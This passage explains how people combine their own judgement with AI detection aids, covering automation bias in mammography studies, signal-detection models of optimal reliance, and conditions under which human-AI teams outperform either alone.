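The mammogram tool that Strigini and colleagues studied puts marks, called *prompts*, on features that a radiologist or other trained *reader* should examine. Its designers wanted it to help readers notice cancers but leave the diagnosis to the readers. In the procedure that best suits this purpose, the reader examines the films alone, then looks at the prompts, and then judges every feature that either the reader or the tool has found. Instructions warned readers not to ignore areas without prompts.

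If readers worked exactly like this, the either-alarm rule would describe how the pair notices cancers, and the reader alone would judge them. The pair's miss rate would then be:

miss rate = share both overlook + (share at least one notices × reader's misjudgement rate)

For example, if both overlooked 5 percent of cancers and the reader misjudged a tenth of the rest, the pair would miss 14.5 percent.

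Strigini and colleagues doubted that this model was safe to use. Readers may not separate noticing from judging, so it is unclear how to measure the two rates. The tool's presence may also change how carefully readers search, in which case data from readers working alone would give the wrong rates. A reader may also judge a feature differently depending on whether they or the tool found it.

### Two miss rates for the human

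Their alternative model makes no assumption about how the reader uses the tool. It treats the reader's decision as the pair's decision and gives the reader a separate miss rate for each kind of output. Let x stand for a class of cases, such as easy or difficult mammograms, which does the same job as a condition in the earlier formulas. For targets in class x:

- m(x) is the AI's miss rate, counting a mark in the wrong place as a miss.
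- h₁(x) is the human's miss rate when the AI has marked the target.
- h₀(x) is the human's miss rate when the AI has missed it.

The pair's miss rate in the class is the average of the human's two rates, weighted by how often each kind of output occurs:

miss rate in class x = [1 − m(x)] × h₁(x) + m(x) × h₀(x)

The overall miss rate is the average of the class miss rates, weighted by the share p(x) of targets in each class. The same formula gives the false-alarm rate if the AI's false-alarm rate replaces m(x) and the human has one false-alarm rate for cases the AI flags and another for cases it passes.

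The earlier team arrangements are special cases of this model. An analyst who accepts every correct mark and otherwise works as if alone has h₁ = 0 and h₀ = h, which gives the either-alarm rule. An analyst who sees only flagged tiles has h₀ = 1. An analyst who ignores the AI, and whose errors are independent of the AI's within each class, has h₁ = h₀ = h and misses as many mines as when working alone.

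Real analysts probably fall somewhere between these cases. The next table adds invented values for h₁ and h₀ to the running example.

| Invented example | Analyst's misses, alone | Misses when the AI marks the mine | Misses when the AI does not | Overall misses with the AI in view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 10% | 4% | 20% | 4.8% |
| Obscured | 50% | 20% | 70% | 40% |
| Average | 22% | – | – | 15.4% |

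This analyst does better with the AI than without it, but misses 15.4 percent of mines, more than twice the 6.35 percent missed under the either-alarm rule. Of the 15.4 percent, 6.3 points are mines that the AI marked and the analyst rejected, and 9.1 points are mines that both missed. Joint misses are more common than the 6.35 percent expected if the two worked separately, because the analyst is less likely to find a mine when the AI doesn't mark it.

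### Easy and difficult mammograms

Strigini and colleagues illustrate the model with numbers they consider realistic in size, though these do not describe any particular tool. In their example, 20 percent of the cancers in a trial are difficult, compared with 10 percent in the population the tool will serve (the field).

| Hypothetical mammograms | Share in trial | Share in field | Tool's miss rate, m | Reader's miss rate if the tool succeeds, h₁ | Reader's miss rate if the tool fails, h₀ | Pair's miss rate |
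|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.143 |
| Difficult | 20% | 10% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.605 |

For difficult cancers, the last column is 0.59 × 0.40 + 0.41 × 0.90 = 0.605. Weighting the two classes by their shares gives a miss rate of 0.235 in the trial and 0.189 in the field. The pair's miss rate is lower in the field only because fewer of the cases there are difficult.

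Suppose engineers can cut the tool's misses tenfold, but in only one of the two classes. Doing so for difficult cancers lowers the pair's miss rate in the field from 0.189 to 0.171. Doing so for easy cancers lowers it only to 0.187, even though they make up nine-tenths of the cancers in the field and cause about 60 percent of the tool's misses there.

Among 1,000 cancers in the field, the first improvement prevents about 57 misses by the tool and the second about 37. The first improvement's 57 extra correct prompts are for easy cancers, which the reader finds almost as often without a correct prompt, so they prevent only about two misses by the reader. The second improvement's 37 are for difficult cancers, where a correct prompt cuts the reader's miss rate from 90 to 40 percent, so they prevent about 18. A test of the tool alone would wrongly favour the first improvement, because the tool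 would miss 4.7 percent of cancers after the first and 6.7 percent after the second.

### The floor and the covariance

The difference between the human's two miss rates determines how much an improvement to the AI is worth:

t(x) = h₀(x) − h₁(x)

In the mammogram example, t is 0.04 for easy cancers and 0.50 for difficult ones. Replacing h₀(x) with h₁(x) + t(x) in the formula for one class gives

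miss rate in class x = h₁(x) + m(x) × t(x)

On a graph of the pair's miss rate against the AI's, this is a straight line with slope t(x) that starts at h₁(x). If t(x) is positive, the pair's miss rate is lowest, at h₁(x), when m(x) is zero. Improving the AI cannot lower it further unless the human also changes. In the example, this minimum for the whole field is 0.9 × 0.14 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.166, so even a perfect AI would prevent only about an eighth of the pair's misses. Training would prevent more if it cut the reader's miss rate on easy cancers by three percentage points, both with and without a correct prompt.

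Averaging over the classes brings back the covariance from the formula for joint misses:

overall miss rate = average of h₁ + (average of m × average of t) + cov(m, t)

For the field, this is 0.166 + 0.009 + 0.014 = 0.189. The covariance contributes 0.014, more than half of the excess above the floor, because the tool fails most often on the cancers where the reader depends on it most. An organisation that knew only the averages would expect a miss rate of 0.175.

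These predictions assume that h₁ and h₀ stay the same when the AI or the mix of cases changes. Readers might become less attentive if they noticed that the tool had improved. Strigini and colleagues think readers would rarely be able to notice, because cancers are rare in screening and the tool misses few of them. If 1 percent of patients have cancer and the tool misses a tenth of the cancers, a reader sees one miss in every 1,000 patients. But prevalence could still change the reader's two rates, as it did when Wolfe and colleagues had people search for rare tools, so the field figure of 0.189 might be too low.

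### When t(x) does not measure influence

Strigini and colleagues warn against reading t(x) as the effect of the AI's failures on the human. A class may mix easier cases, on which both usually succeed, with harder ones, on which both usually fail, and t(x) is then large even if the human pays no attention to the AI. They suggest calling t(x) a "coherence index", a measure of how closely the human's successes follow the AI's.

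The invented example of thin and thick cover, both recorded as "obscured", shows how large this effect can be. The analyst in that example never sees the AI's output, so it can't influence them, but they still miss 69 percent of the mines the AI misses and 37.5 percent of those it finds, which gives a t of 0.31.

In real data too, counting how often people match an AI's errors can overstate how often they copy it. In the trial described in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with an AI's prediction in view. The prediction was wrong in 120 cases, and the pathologists' answer matched it in 93 of them. In 81 of those 93 cases, the pathologist's diagnosis without the AI was also wrong, so only 12 answers changed from right to wrong.

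To measure influence, researchers need to know how the human does on the same cases without the AI. Write u₁ for the unaided miss rate on targets that the AI finds and u₀ for the unaided rate on targets that it misses. Within one class, the AI changes the human's miss rate by

m × (h₀ − u₀) − (1 − m) × (u₁ − h₁)

The first term is the harm when the AI misses a target, and the second is the benefit of its correct marks. On obscured ground in the running example, the harm is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and the benefit is 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, so the analyst's miss rate falls from 50 to 40 percent. If the AI missed more than 60 percent of the mines on obscured ground and the analyst's reactions stayed the same, the harm would exceed the benefit.

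### Readers with and without prompts

The harm term measures *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output, including the absence of a prompt, against other evidence. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, set out to estimate how often readers miss a cancer that the tool has missed. An earlier British trial of the same tool, the R2 ImageChecker, contained only about 16 cancers that the tool had missed, so they assembled a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them with cancer. The tool had missed 20 of these cancers, placing prompts only in the wrong place on 11 and no prompts on the other nine.

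Twenty readers who had taken part in the earlier trial judged the cases with the prompts. They found only 52 percent of the cancers, far fewer than expected. The researchers could not tell whether the tool had misled the readers or the cancers were hard to see, so they asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without prompts.

| Tool's output | Cancers | Sensitivity of the 20 readers with prompts | Sensitivity of the 19 readers without prompts |
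|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer correctly marked | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| Prompts only in the wrong place | 11 | 53% | 66% |
| No prompts | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% |

Both explanations were partly right. Readers without the tool's prompts also did much worse on the cancers it had missed, finding 57 percent of them compared with 90 percent of those it had marked, so their t is 0.33. For readers with prompts, t is 0.42. Most of that 0.42 therefore reflects the difficulty of the cases.

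But difficulty cannot explain why readers who used the tool found fewer of the same cancers. Six experienced readers later reviewed the cancers, and from their answers the researchers judged that six of the 30 were probably invisible on mammograms. Excluding these raised sensitivity in both groups, but the gap remained. For the remaining cancers that had no prompts, sensitivity was 33 percent in the group that used the tool and 54 percent in the group that did not.

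The main weakness is that the researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random. They planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Radiologists made up 12 of the 20 readers with prompts and six of the 19 without, and the groups may have differed in other ways. Readers with prompts also found fewer of the cancers that the prompts correctly marked. That difference was not statistically significant, but correct prompts should have the opposite effect, so part of the overall gap may come from differences between the readers.

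Alberdi and colleagues offer two explanations for the effect of seeing no prompts, and both may be true. Readers may have searched less carefully, or they may have noticed something suspicious and taken the missing prompt as reassurance. Signal detection theory gives a rough way to separate the two, because reassurance raises the threshold, while an incomplete search mostly looks like a lower d′. On cases with no prompts, readers using the tool found fewer cancers but correctly passed 94 percent of the cases without cancer, compared with 88 percent for readers without the tool. If a higher threshold had been the only change, sensitivity with the tool would have been about 32 percent, compared with 46 percent without it. It was 21 percent, so a higher threshold explains a little over half of the drop. This split is only approximate because the rates are pooled and come from different readers.

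The readers had some reason to treat a lack of prompts as evidence against cancer. In each set of 60 cases in the earlier trial, one or two cases with cancer and six to 11 cases without cancer had no prompts. In the new set, nine of the 27 cases with no prompts were cancers. Nobody told the readers about the change, and some did not notice it. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, four thought the tool had missed the usual proportion of cancers, and five found its prompts more useful than before.

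The experiment therefore measures what happens when a tool that people have learned to trust suddenly starts missing far more targets. This could happen when a mine survey moves to a new region, since some detectors lost recall sharply on unfamiliar sites. The experiment is less informative about the same tool in routine use.

### The most able readers and the hardest cancers

The earlier trial has a better design for measuring influence, because each of its 50 readers judged the same 180 cases both with and without prompts, in random order. The original analysis found that prompts had no significant effect on average sensitivity or specificity. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues looked for opposite effects that might have cancelled out in these averages.

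They used readings without prompts to define both a cancer's difficulty, as the share of readers who missed it, and a reader's discriminating ability, as sensitivity plus specificity minus one. They then fitted logistic curves, separately for readings with and without prompts, to estimate how the chance of finding a cancer depended on both quantities. They estimated the tool's effect as the difference between the two sets of curves.

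The 44 less discriminating readers gained 0.016 in sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers (95 percent confidence interval 0.003 to 0.028). The six most discriminating readers lost 0.145 on the 15 most difficult cancers (interval 0.034 to 0.257). That is about 32 more correct readings out of 1,980 for the first group and 13 fewer out of 90 for the second.

The trial also gives evidence of the unfavourable covariance in the 2003 model. The tool correctly marked 82 percent of the easier cancers but only 27 percent of the difficult ones, so it helped readers least with the cancers where they most needed help.

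The loss among the most able readers is less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Povyakalo and colleagues call their analysis exploratory, and they chose the group boundaries after seeing the estimated effects. They also ranked the readers by the same unaided readings that served as the baseline. Some of the top six probably had a lucky session, so their scores would tend to fall in any other session, with or without prompts.

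Without prompts, these six found 40 percent of the difficult cancers, while the other readers found 29 percent. If that 11-point lead were entirely luck, they would be expected to lose it in another session, and a drop of that size is well within the confidence interval. Povyakalo and colleagues considered this problem and thought it unlikely to matter much, because a reader's discriminating ability was only weakly related to sensitivity. Their finding is a good reason to look for such effects in new data, but it does not establish that prompts harm the best readers.

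### Automation bias with current AI

The experiments of 2004 and 2013 both concern an old prompting system that placed about two prompts on every case, so most prompts were false and readers learned to dismiss them. Current systems also give each suspicious region a score. Taib, Partridge and colleagues tested one such system, made by Lunit, in *Automation bias in action* (2026). Their ten readers came from the English breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They judged 60 cases without the AI and the same cases with it six weeks later, while cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy cases on which it had raised a false alarm.

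On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without the AI to 39 percent with it. This drop is larger than in the 2004 experiments, and here the same people read the same films with and without the AI. With the AI, they also looked at slightly fewer places per second on these films (0.44 compared with 0.47). This small change seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, although the average could include a few searches that ended much too early.

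On healthy cases where the AI raised a false alarm, the readers' specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent when they saw its output, even though following the AI would have led them to wrongly flag more of these cases. An example in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* suggests why. On one healthy mammogram, the AI marked three regions but gave them scores of only 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged the case without the AI, and only two did with it. The low scores may have reassured them despite the marks.

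The readers therefore seem to have raised their threshold in the second round. If a shift large enough to explain the gain in specificity also applied to the missed cancers, sensitivity on them would have fallen to about 51 percent, accounting for 20 of the 32 points lost. The AI may not have caused the whole shift, because every reader used it in the second round, and people may judge familiar cases differently. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) lists further limits that the researchers acknowledge, including the use of a single vendor's software and the readers' limited experience with AI.

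The AI missed 14 of the 40 cancers in this test, so the overall effect on sensitivity would look worse than with a more reliable AI. Suppose that the absence of a mark always lowers the reader's sensitivity by 32 points on the cancers an AI misses. If the AI misses 35 percent of cancers, its marks must raise sensitivity by about 17 points on the others to keep the reader's overall sensitivity unchanged. If it misses 10 percent, they need to raise it by fewer than four. Only trials in routine screening can show the net effect in practice.

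A larger experiment found a clearer overall benefit. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), radiologists read equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer, again first without a commercial AI and then with it after six weeks. Sensitivity fell from 81 to 75 percent, but specificity rose from 67 to 86 percent. In signal detection terms, d′ rose from about 1.3 to 1.75, so the radiologists told cancers from healthy cases better with the AI. They missed more cancers because their threshold for flagging a case also rose. In this test, where half the cases were cancers, the AI was an improvement only if a missed cancer is less than about three times as bad as a false alarm.

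Experience may protect people better against a wrong mark than against a missing one, since an expert can examine a wrong mark and reject it. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged 20 brain scans with and without an AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 percent among inexperienced readers but stayed at 63 percent among very experienced ones. However, the experienced mammogram readers in the study by Taib and colleagues still missed far more of the cancers that the AI had left unmarked.

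Experienced evaluators can be misled even when the AI gives an explicit answer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong, compared with 80 and 20 percent for inexperienced radiologists. Both gaps are versions of t, but here the experimenters controlled which suggestions were wrong. If they chose mammograms of similar difficulty for the right and wrong suggestions, most of each gap is due to the advice.

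## How well people weigh an AI's answer

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* defines *disuse* of an automated aid as rejecting its correct advice and *misuse* as accepting its incorrect advice. But even an ideal user would sometimes do both, because nobody knows in advance which advice is wrong. To tell whether people rely on an AI too much or too little, we need to know the best way to respond to its answers.

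### The contingent-criterion model

Robinson and Sorkin proposed a model of that response in 1985, called the *contingent-criterion model*. The AI answers first, and the human then judges the same case, using a lower threshold after an alarm and a higher one after silence. The AI's answer does not change how well the human sees the case, so d′ stays the same.

The best size for each shift follows from signal detection theory. Measure the human's evidence x from the midpoint between the two bell curves. Evidence of strength x is then e^(d′x) times as probable with a target as without one. Let p be the probability of a target given the AI's answer. If misses and false alarms are equally costly, the human should flag the case when

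p/(1 − p) × e^(d′x) > 1

Taking logarithms gives the best threshold, again measured from the midpoint:

best shift = ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

This is the earlier formula for the best threshold, with the prevalence replaced by the probability of a target after the AI's answer. *Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions*, an online supplement to a psychology paper, uses the same formula. The formula is valid only if the AI's errors are independent of the human's evidence.

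Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all cases contain a target and the AI is right on 93 percent of cases with a target and 93 percent of those without. The human has a d′ of 1.5 and is right on 77 percent of cases alone. After an alarm, p is 0.93, so the best threshold is ln(0.07/0.93)/1.5, or 1.72 below the midpoint. After silence, it is 1.72 above. With these thresholds, the human finds 99.3 percent of the targets that the AI flags and 16.5 percent of those it misses:

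sensitivity = 0.93 × 0.993 + 0.07 × 0.165 = 0.935

Specificity is the same by symmetry, so the pair is right on 93.5 percent of cases. If the human shifts the threshold in the right direction but only half as far, accuracy falls to 91.2 percent, which is worse than the AI alone. The next table repeats the calculation for other AIs paired with the same human.

| Invented example: accuracy of the AI | Best shift | Accuracy with the best shifts | Accuracy with half-sized shifts | Increase in errors from half-sized shifts |
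|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.27 | 78.1% | 77.9% | 1% |
| 85% | 1.16 | 87.7% | 85.7% | 17% |
| 93% | 1.72 | 93.5% | 91.2% | 36% |
| 96% | 2.12 | 96.1% | 94.1% | 52% |

When an AI is strong, a human can improve on its accuracy only slightly but can do much worse by ignoring it. With the 93 percent AI, perfect judgment about when to override it adds half a percentage point to its accuracy, while ignoring it lowers accuracy by 16 points. The human has to make about 72 percent of the best shift toward the AI's answers to match its accuracy. Shifting too far does much less harm with this AI, because someone who copies every answer ends up only half a point below the best result.

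In the mammogram experiments, readers missed more cancers when the tool had not marked them. The model also shows that such a rise in misses does not prove that people trust the AI too much. Working alone, the human in this example misses 23 percent of the targets that the AI misses. With the best possible shifts, the human misses about 84 percent of them, but the gain on the far more numerous targets that the AI flags outweighs this loss.

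When prevalence or the relative harm of misses and false alarms differs from this simple case, the human should start from the best unaided threshold and shift it by the logarithm of the AI answer's likelihood ratio, divided by the human's d′. In the mine example, an alarm on clear ground should lower the analyst's threshold by 0.77, and silence should raise it by 0.99. On obscured ground, an alarm should lower it by 1.06, and silence should raise it by 0.67. An alarm should move the threshold further on obscured ground, even though the AI's alarms are less reliable there, because the analyst's own evidence is also weaker.

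### Sorting dots with a 93 percent reliable aid

Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, tested how close people come to the best response. Across three experiments, 113 participants judged whether images contained more blue or more orange dots. The more common colour made up about 52 percent of the dots. Each participant judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that showed its answer before the image appeared. The aid had a d′ of 3, and participants were told that it was right 93 percent of the time.

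With orange counted as the target, participants in the first experiment found 82 percent of targets alone and 90 percent with the aid, while their false alarm rate fell from 14 to 10 percent. The other two experiments gave nearly the same results. Across all three, the aid raised d′ by 0.54 (95 percent interval 0.40 to 0.67). But participants with the aid were right only about 90 percent of the time, less often than the aid itself, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

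Bartlett and McCarley compared this performance with seven strategies for combining the two judgments. They used each participant's unaided results to calculate the d′ that each strategy would have given.

| Strategy | What it does | Predicted d′ minus measured d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages the evidence of both, giving more weight to the better judge | +1.00 |
| Uniform weighting | Averages the evidence of both with equal weights | +0.92 |
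| Best contingent criterion | Makes the best shift after each answer | +0.69 |
| Either-alarm rule | Says "target" if at least one does | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Always follows the better judge | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid in 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
| Coin flip | Follows the aid in half of disagreements | −0.27 |

Probability matching came closest, but participants probably weren't using it, because it did not fit their thresholds after each answer. On average, they lowered the threshold by 0.54 after one answer and raised it by 0.60 after the other. The best shift was 1.19 each way, so they shifted about half as far as they should have, as in the invented example.

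Another explanation fits the data equally well: participants may have given in to the aid on some of the disagreements, however strong their own evidence was. Bartlett and McCarley prefer the contingent-criterion model because the rival fits only if people's rates of giving in are spread evenly between never and always, with no common tendency. They suggest that the two explanations could be distinguished by testing whether people override the aid mainly when their own evidence is strong, as the contingent-criterion model predicts, or equally often regardless of its strength, as the rival predicts.

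Small shifts probably don't fully explain the measured accuracy. For someone of average ability in these experiments, shifts of the average size would have given about 92 percent accuracy, slightly above the measured 90. Differences between participants could account for some of this gap. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*, found that a mixture of the two explanations fit best, with people shifting too little on some trials and deferring outright on others.

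In two of the three experiments, the aid also showed a number for the strength of its evidence. Someone who used this number well could have beaten even the best contingent-criterion strategy. In the invented case with the 93 percent AI, showing a score instead of a yes or no raises the best possible accuracy from 93.5 to 95.1 percent. But participants did no better with the number than without it, even though they could have followed a simple rule, such as deferring to the aid when its number was high and trusting themselves when it was low.

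People seem to combine judgments better with one another than with a machine. In the conference talk *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, McCarley (2020) reported that people using an aid with a d′ of 3 were substantially less efficient than pairs of human collaborators. The difficulty of combining two opinions therefore does not fully explain why people use aids so poorly.

### More reliable aids and harder tasks

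In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2020), participants worked alone or with an aid that was right 60, 85 or 96 percent of the time. Only the two more accurate aids improved d′. Participants came close to the best possible performance with the 60 percent aid but fell far short of it with the other two.

Someone who underuses every aid will look efficient with a poor one, because the best strategy with an aid little better than a coin toss is nearly to ignore it. People's efficiency with the poor aid therefore doesn't show that they used it skilfully. In the table's invented figures, which follow the same pattern, always making half the best shift adds 1 percent to the errors when the AI is 60 percent accurate and 52 percent when it is 96 percent accurate.

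*Leaving money on the table* (2025) extended the test to tasks of different difficulty. Each of the 127 participants worked at one level of difficulty, with an aid at one level of reliability, and made judgments with and without the aid. With it, participants performed below the best possible level in every condition. The shortfall was largest when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. The study attributes this to people failing to rely more on an aid when it is more reliable or when the task is harder.

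Difficulty matters because, under the formula, the best shift is inversely proportional to the human's d′. If a harder task halves the human's d′ in the invented case to 0.75 while the AI stays 93 percent accurate, the best shift doubles to 3.45, which amounts to copying the AI almost every time. A person who still shifts by 0.86 would be right in only 85 percent of cases, eight points below the AI alone.

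These experiments varied the aid's reliability separately from the difficulty of the human's task. In a mine survey the two are linked, so an analyst who finds a tile difficult cannot assume that the AI is reliable on it. The analyst needs to know how reliable the AI is on that kind of ground.

### Nurses with right and wrong predictions

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes the opposite problem in a study of 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods asked each participant to review ten patients remotely and rate their concern about each from 0 to 10. Good performance meant giving high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others. All participants saw vital signs, laboratory results and demographic data. In some experimental conditions they also saw an AI's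 estimate of the percentage chance of an emergency, its notes on the relevant data, or both. In others they saw neither.

Accurate AI predictions improved nurses' performance by 50 to 60 percent, while the most inaccurate ones reduced it by more than 100 percent. These figures are changes in a score based on concern ratings, so they can't be converted into miss rates or compared directly with the dot experiments. They can still be used to estimate roughly how reliable the AI would need to be. If every correct prediction added 55 percent to the score and every wrong one subtracted 110 percent, the AI would have to be right in more than two-thirds of cases for nurses to benefit on average. Milder errors would do less harm, so the real break-even point is probably lower.

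Even an ideal user does worse when the AI's prediction is wrong, so that harm alone does not show over-reliance. Stronger evidence is that the AI's notes had very little effect on participants' ratings, even though the noted data sometimes did not support a wrong prediction, which gave participants a reason on screen to doubt it. Rayo says the prediction, displayed as a solid red bar, overwhelmed whatever influence the notes had.

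### Why people trust one aid too little and another too much

Participants in the dot experiments could do their simple task fairly well alone, which may have made them confident enough to overrule the aid. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, review earlier research in which people disregarded automated advice when they trusted themselves more than the automation. People also tend to overestimate their ability, especially on tasks that look easy. A nursing student judging whether a patient will deteriorate has less reason to be so confident.

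Even an ideal user should rely less on the AI as their expertise grows, because someone with a higher d′ needs a smaller shift. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) describes a study of skin-disease diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to an AI even when it was wrong, while clinicians caught its errors. But expertise does not reliably prevent such deference, since experienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions about mammograms.

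How an AI's answer is displayed also matters, but the evidence is mixed. The red bar may have made the prediction hard for the nurses to ignore. Changing the display made little difference in the dot task. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (Bartlett, 2018) compared raw signal levels, confidence ratings, likelihood ratios, and descriptions in words with and without a spatial scale, and performance remained highly inefficient with every format. A more striking display may lead people to follow an AI more often without helping them notice when it is wrong.

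Participants in the 2017 experiments learned after every image whether they had been right, so lack of feedback cannot explain why they under-used the aid. In one experiment they also gained five points for each correct answer and lost five for each error, with no clear benefit. Telling people how accurate an aid is may not be enough if they don't believe the figure. Zhang and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse task in which the aid was always 75 percent reliable, but the experimenters told different groups that it was 60, 75 or 90 percent reliable. Even the group that heard the correct figure underestimated the aid. One proposed reason is that people expect machines to be perfect and so give too much weight to the errors they see.

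In real detection work, feedback is usually incomplete as well. When mines are rare, most of the AI's flags are false, so an analyst who investigates them constantly sees false alarms but may never learn about the mines the AI missed. The analyst therefore learns to distrust the AI when it flags something and to trust it when it doesn't, even though a missed mine is a more serious error than a false alarm.

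An AI is even harder to use when its reliability changes from case to case. Zhang and colleagues gave participants aids that were right 82 or 50 percent of the time in separate sessions, each with its own avatar. When they mixed aids of different reliability at random in a second experiment, reliability had less influence on performance. A mine survey resembles the mixed condition, because the AI may be reliable on one tile and poor on the next.

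The consequences of disagreeing with an aid may also differ between settings, but none of these experiments isolates their effect. In the dot task, the penalty for an error was the same whether a participant had followed the aid or overruled it. A nurse who dismisses a correct warning may have to justify that decision to colleagues or a court, while a nurse who follows a wrong one can blame the machine. This would encourage people to follow alarms, but not necessarily to trust the machine when it gives no alarm. There is some evidence that high stakes can also make people rely less on an aid. In visual-search research cited by Zhang and colleagues, people used an aid more when experimenters labelled a task as difficult, but relied more on themselves when a task with that label carried a higher reward.

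### Aids prone to false alarms or misses

Two AIs with the same overall accuracy can require very different responses. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all cases contain a target and both AIs are right on 90 percent of cases. The first misses 2 percent of targets and raises false alarms on 18 percent of cases without a target. The second misses 18 percent and raises false alarms on 2 percent.

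| Invented example | Chance of a target after an alarm | Chance of a target after silence | Best shift after an alarm, d′ = 1.5 | Best shift after silence, d′ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI prone to false alarms | 84% | 2% | −1.13 | +2.48 |
| AI prone to misses | 98% | 16% | −2.48 | +1.13 |

A human working with an AI prone to false alarms should check each alarm carefully but can relax when the AI is silent. If the AI is prone to misses instead, the human can act quickly on alarms but has to keep searching when there are none. Researchers call readiness to act on alarms *compliance* and readiness to relax when the AI is silent *reliance*.

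An AI that often gives false alarms interrupts other work, and people may start to answer its alarms slowly or ignore them, including the correct ones. An AI that often misses targets forces people to keep checking the original images, which leaves less attention for anything else. If people responded to each kind of error separately, false alarms would reduce only compliance and misses only reliance. In practice, someone annoyed by false alarms may lose trust in the whole system, even though its silence is strong evidence that no target is present.

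Earlier research suggested that false alarms damage human performance more than misses do. Bartlett tested this in a simulated baggage-screening task with a 95 percent reliable aid. She varied whether the aid tended towards false alarms or misses, and separately varied which of the two the participants tended towards. She found no evidence that the aid's false alarms did more harm than its misses. But an aid that is wrong once in 20 cases exposes people to few errors of either kind, so the result may not apply to less reliable systems or to searches where nearly every alarm is false.

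### When overriding the AI pays

A human who makes the final decision improves on the AI only if their correct overrides outnumber their wrong ones. In the invented example with the 93 percent AI, a human who makes the best shifts overrides about 18 of every 1,000 answers and is right on 12 of them. A human who makes shifts half that size overrides about 82 and is right on only 32.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, turn this into formal conditions for *synergy*, meaning that the final decisions are more accurate than either the human or the AI alone. They compare the human's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer. If the final answer never departs from an answer on which the human and AI agree, synergy requires two things:

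- **Human correction:** when the final answer follows the human against the AI, the human is right more than half the time.
- **Algorithmic correction:** when the final answer follows the AI against the human, the AI is right more than half the time.

Together these conditions are also sufficient. If the AI is more accurate than the human, only human correction needs checking, because it then implies the other condition. People sometimes change an answer even though the AI agreed with it, so the general version of the theorem also counts how many of these changes help and how many hurt. The theorem counts successes and failures, so it shows where a team loses accuracy but does not predict how people will behave.

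Campagner and colleagues applied it to seven medical datasets in which clinicians answered alone, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. Five of the datasets used simulated AIs. The last two columns below are calculated from their published counts.

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Final answer | Disagreements in which the human kept the first answer | Share of those in which the human was right |
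|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 87% | 46% |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 68% | 41% |
| Bleeding risk, endoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 70% | 39% |
| Bowel lesions, endoscopy | 78% | 81% | 80% | 74% | 49% |
| Ulcerative colitis, endoscopy | 83% | 80% | 84% | 73% | 59% |
| Colorectal lesions, endoscopy | 77% | 73% | 80% | 47% | 79% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 56% | 83% |

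Synergy appeared in the last three tasks, where the human alone was at least as accurate as the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the human alone, human correction failed, and the clinicians would have done better by copying the AI. Algorithmic correction held in all seven tasks.

In the four failures, clinicians kept their own answer in 68 to 87 percent of disagreements with the AI, and more than half of these overrides were wrong. Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's readiness to correct it, but the frequent overrides look more like the under-use in the dot experiments. The clinicians may also have been less willing to change their answers because they had to commit to them before seeing the AI's.

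The rule that an override should be right more than half the time treats misses and false alarms as equally serious. When a missed mine does far more harm than a false alarm, an analyst can be right to flag tiles that the AI passed, even if nearly all of them turn out to be empty.

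## Team design: order of review, thresholds and extra readers

An organisation whose analysts weigh an AI's advice badly can change the review process instead of the analysts. It can choose when they see the AI's answer, the threshold at which the AI flags a case, which cases a person examines and how many people examine them.

### When the analyst sees the AI's answer

An analyst can see the AI's answer from the start, after recording a judgement of their own, or never. Seeing it from the start takes the least time. In the invented example, the analyst who saw the AI's answers from the start accepted 60 percent of its correct marks on mines they would have missed alone, but still missed 15.4 percent of all mines.

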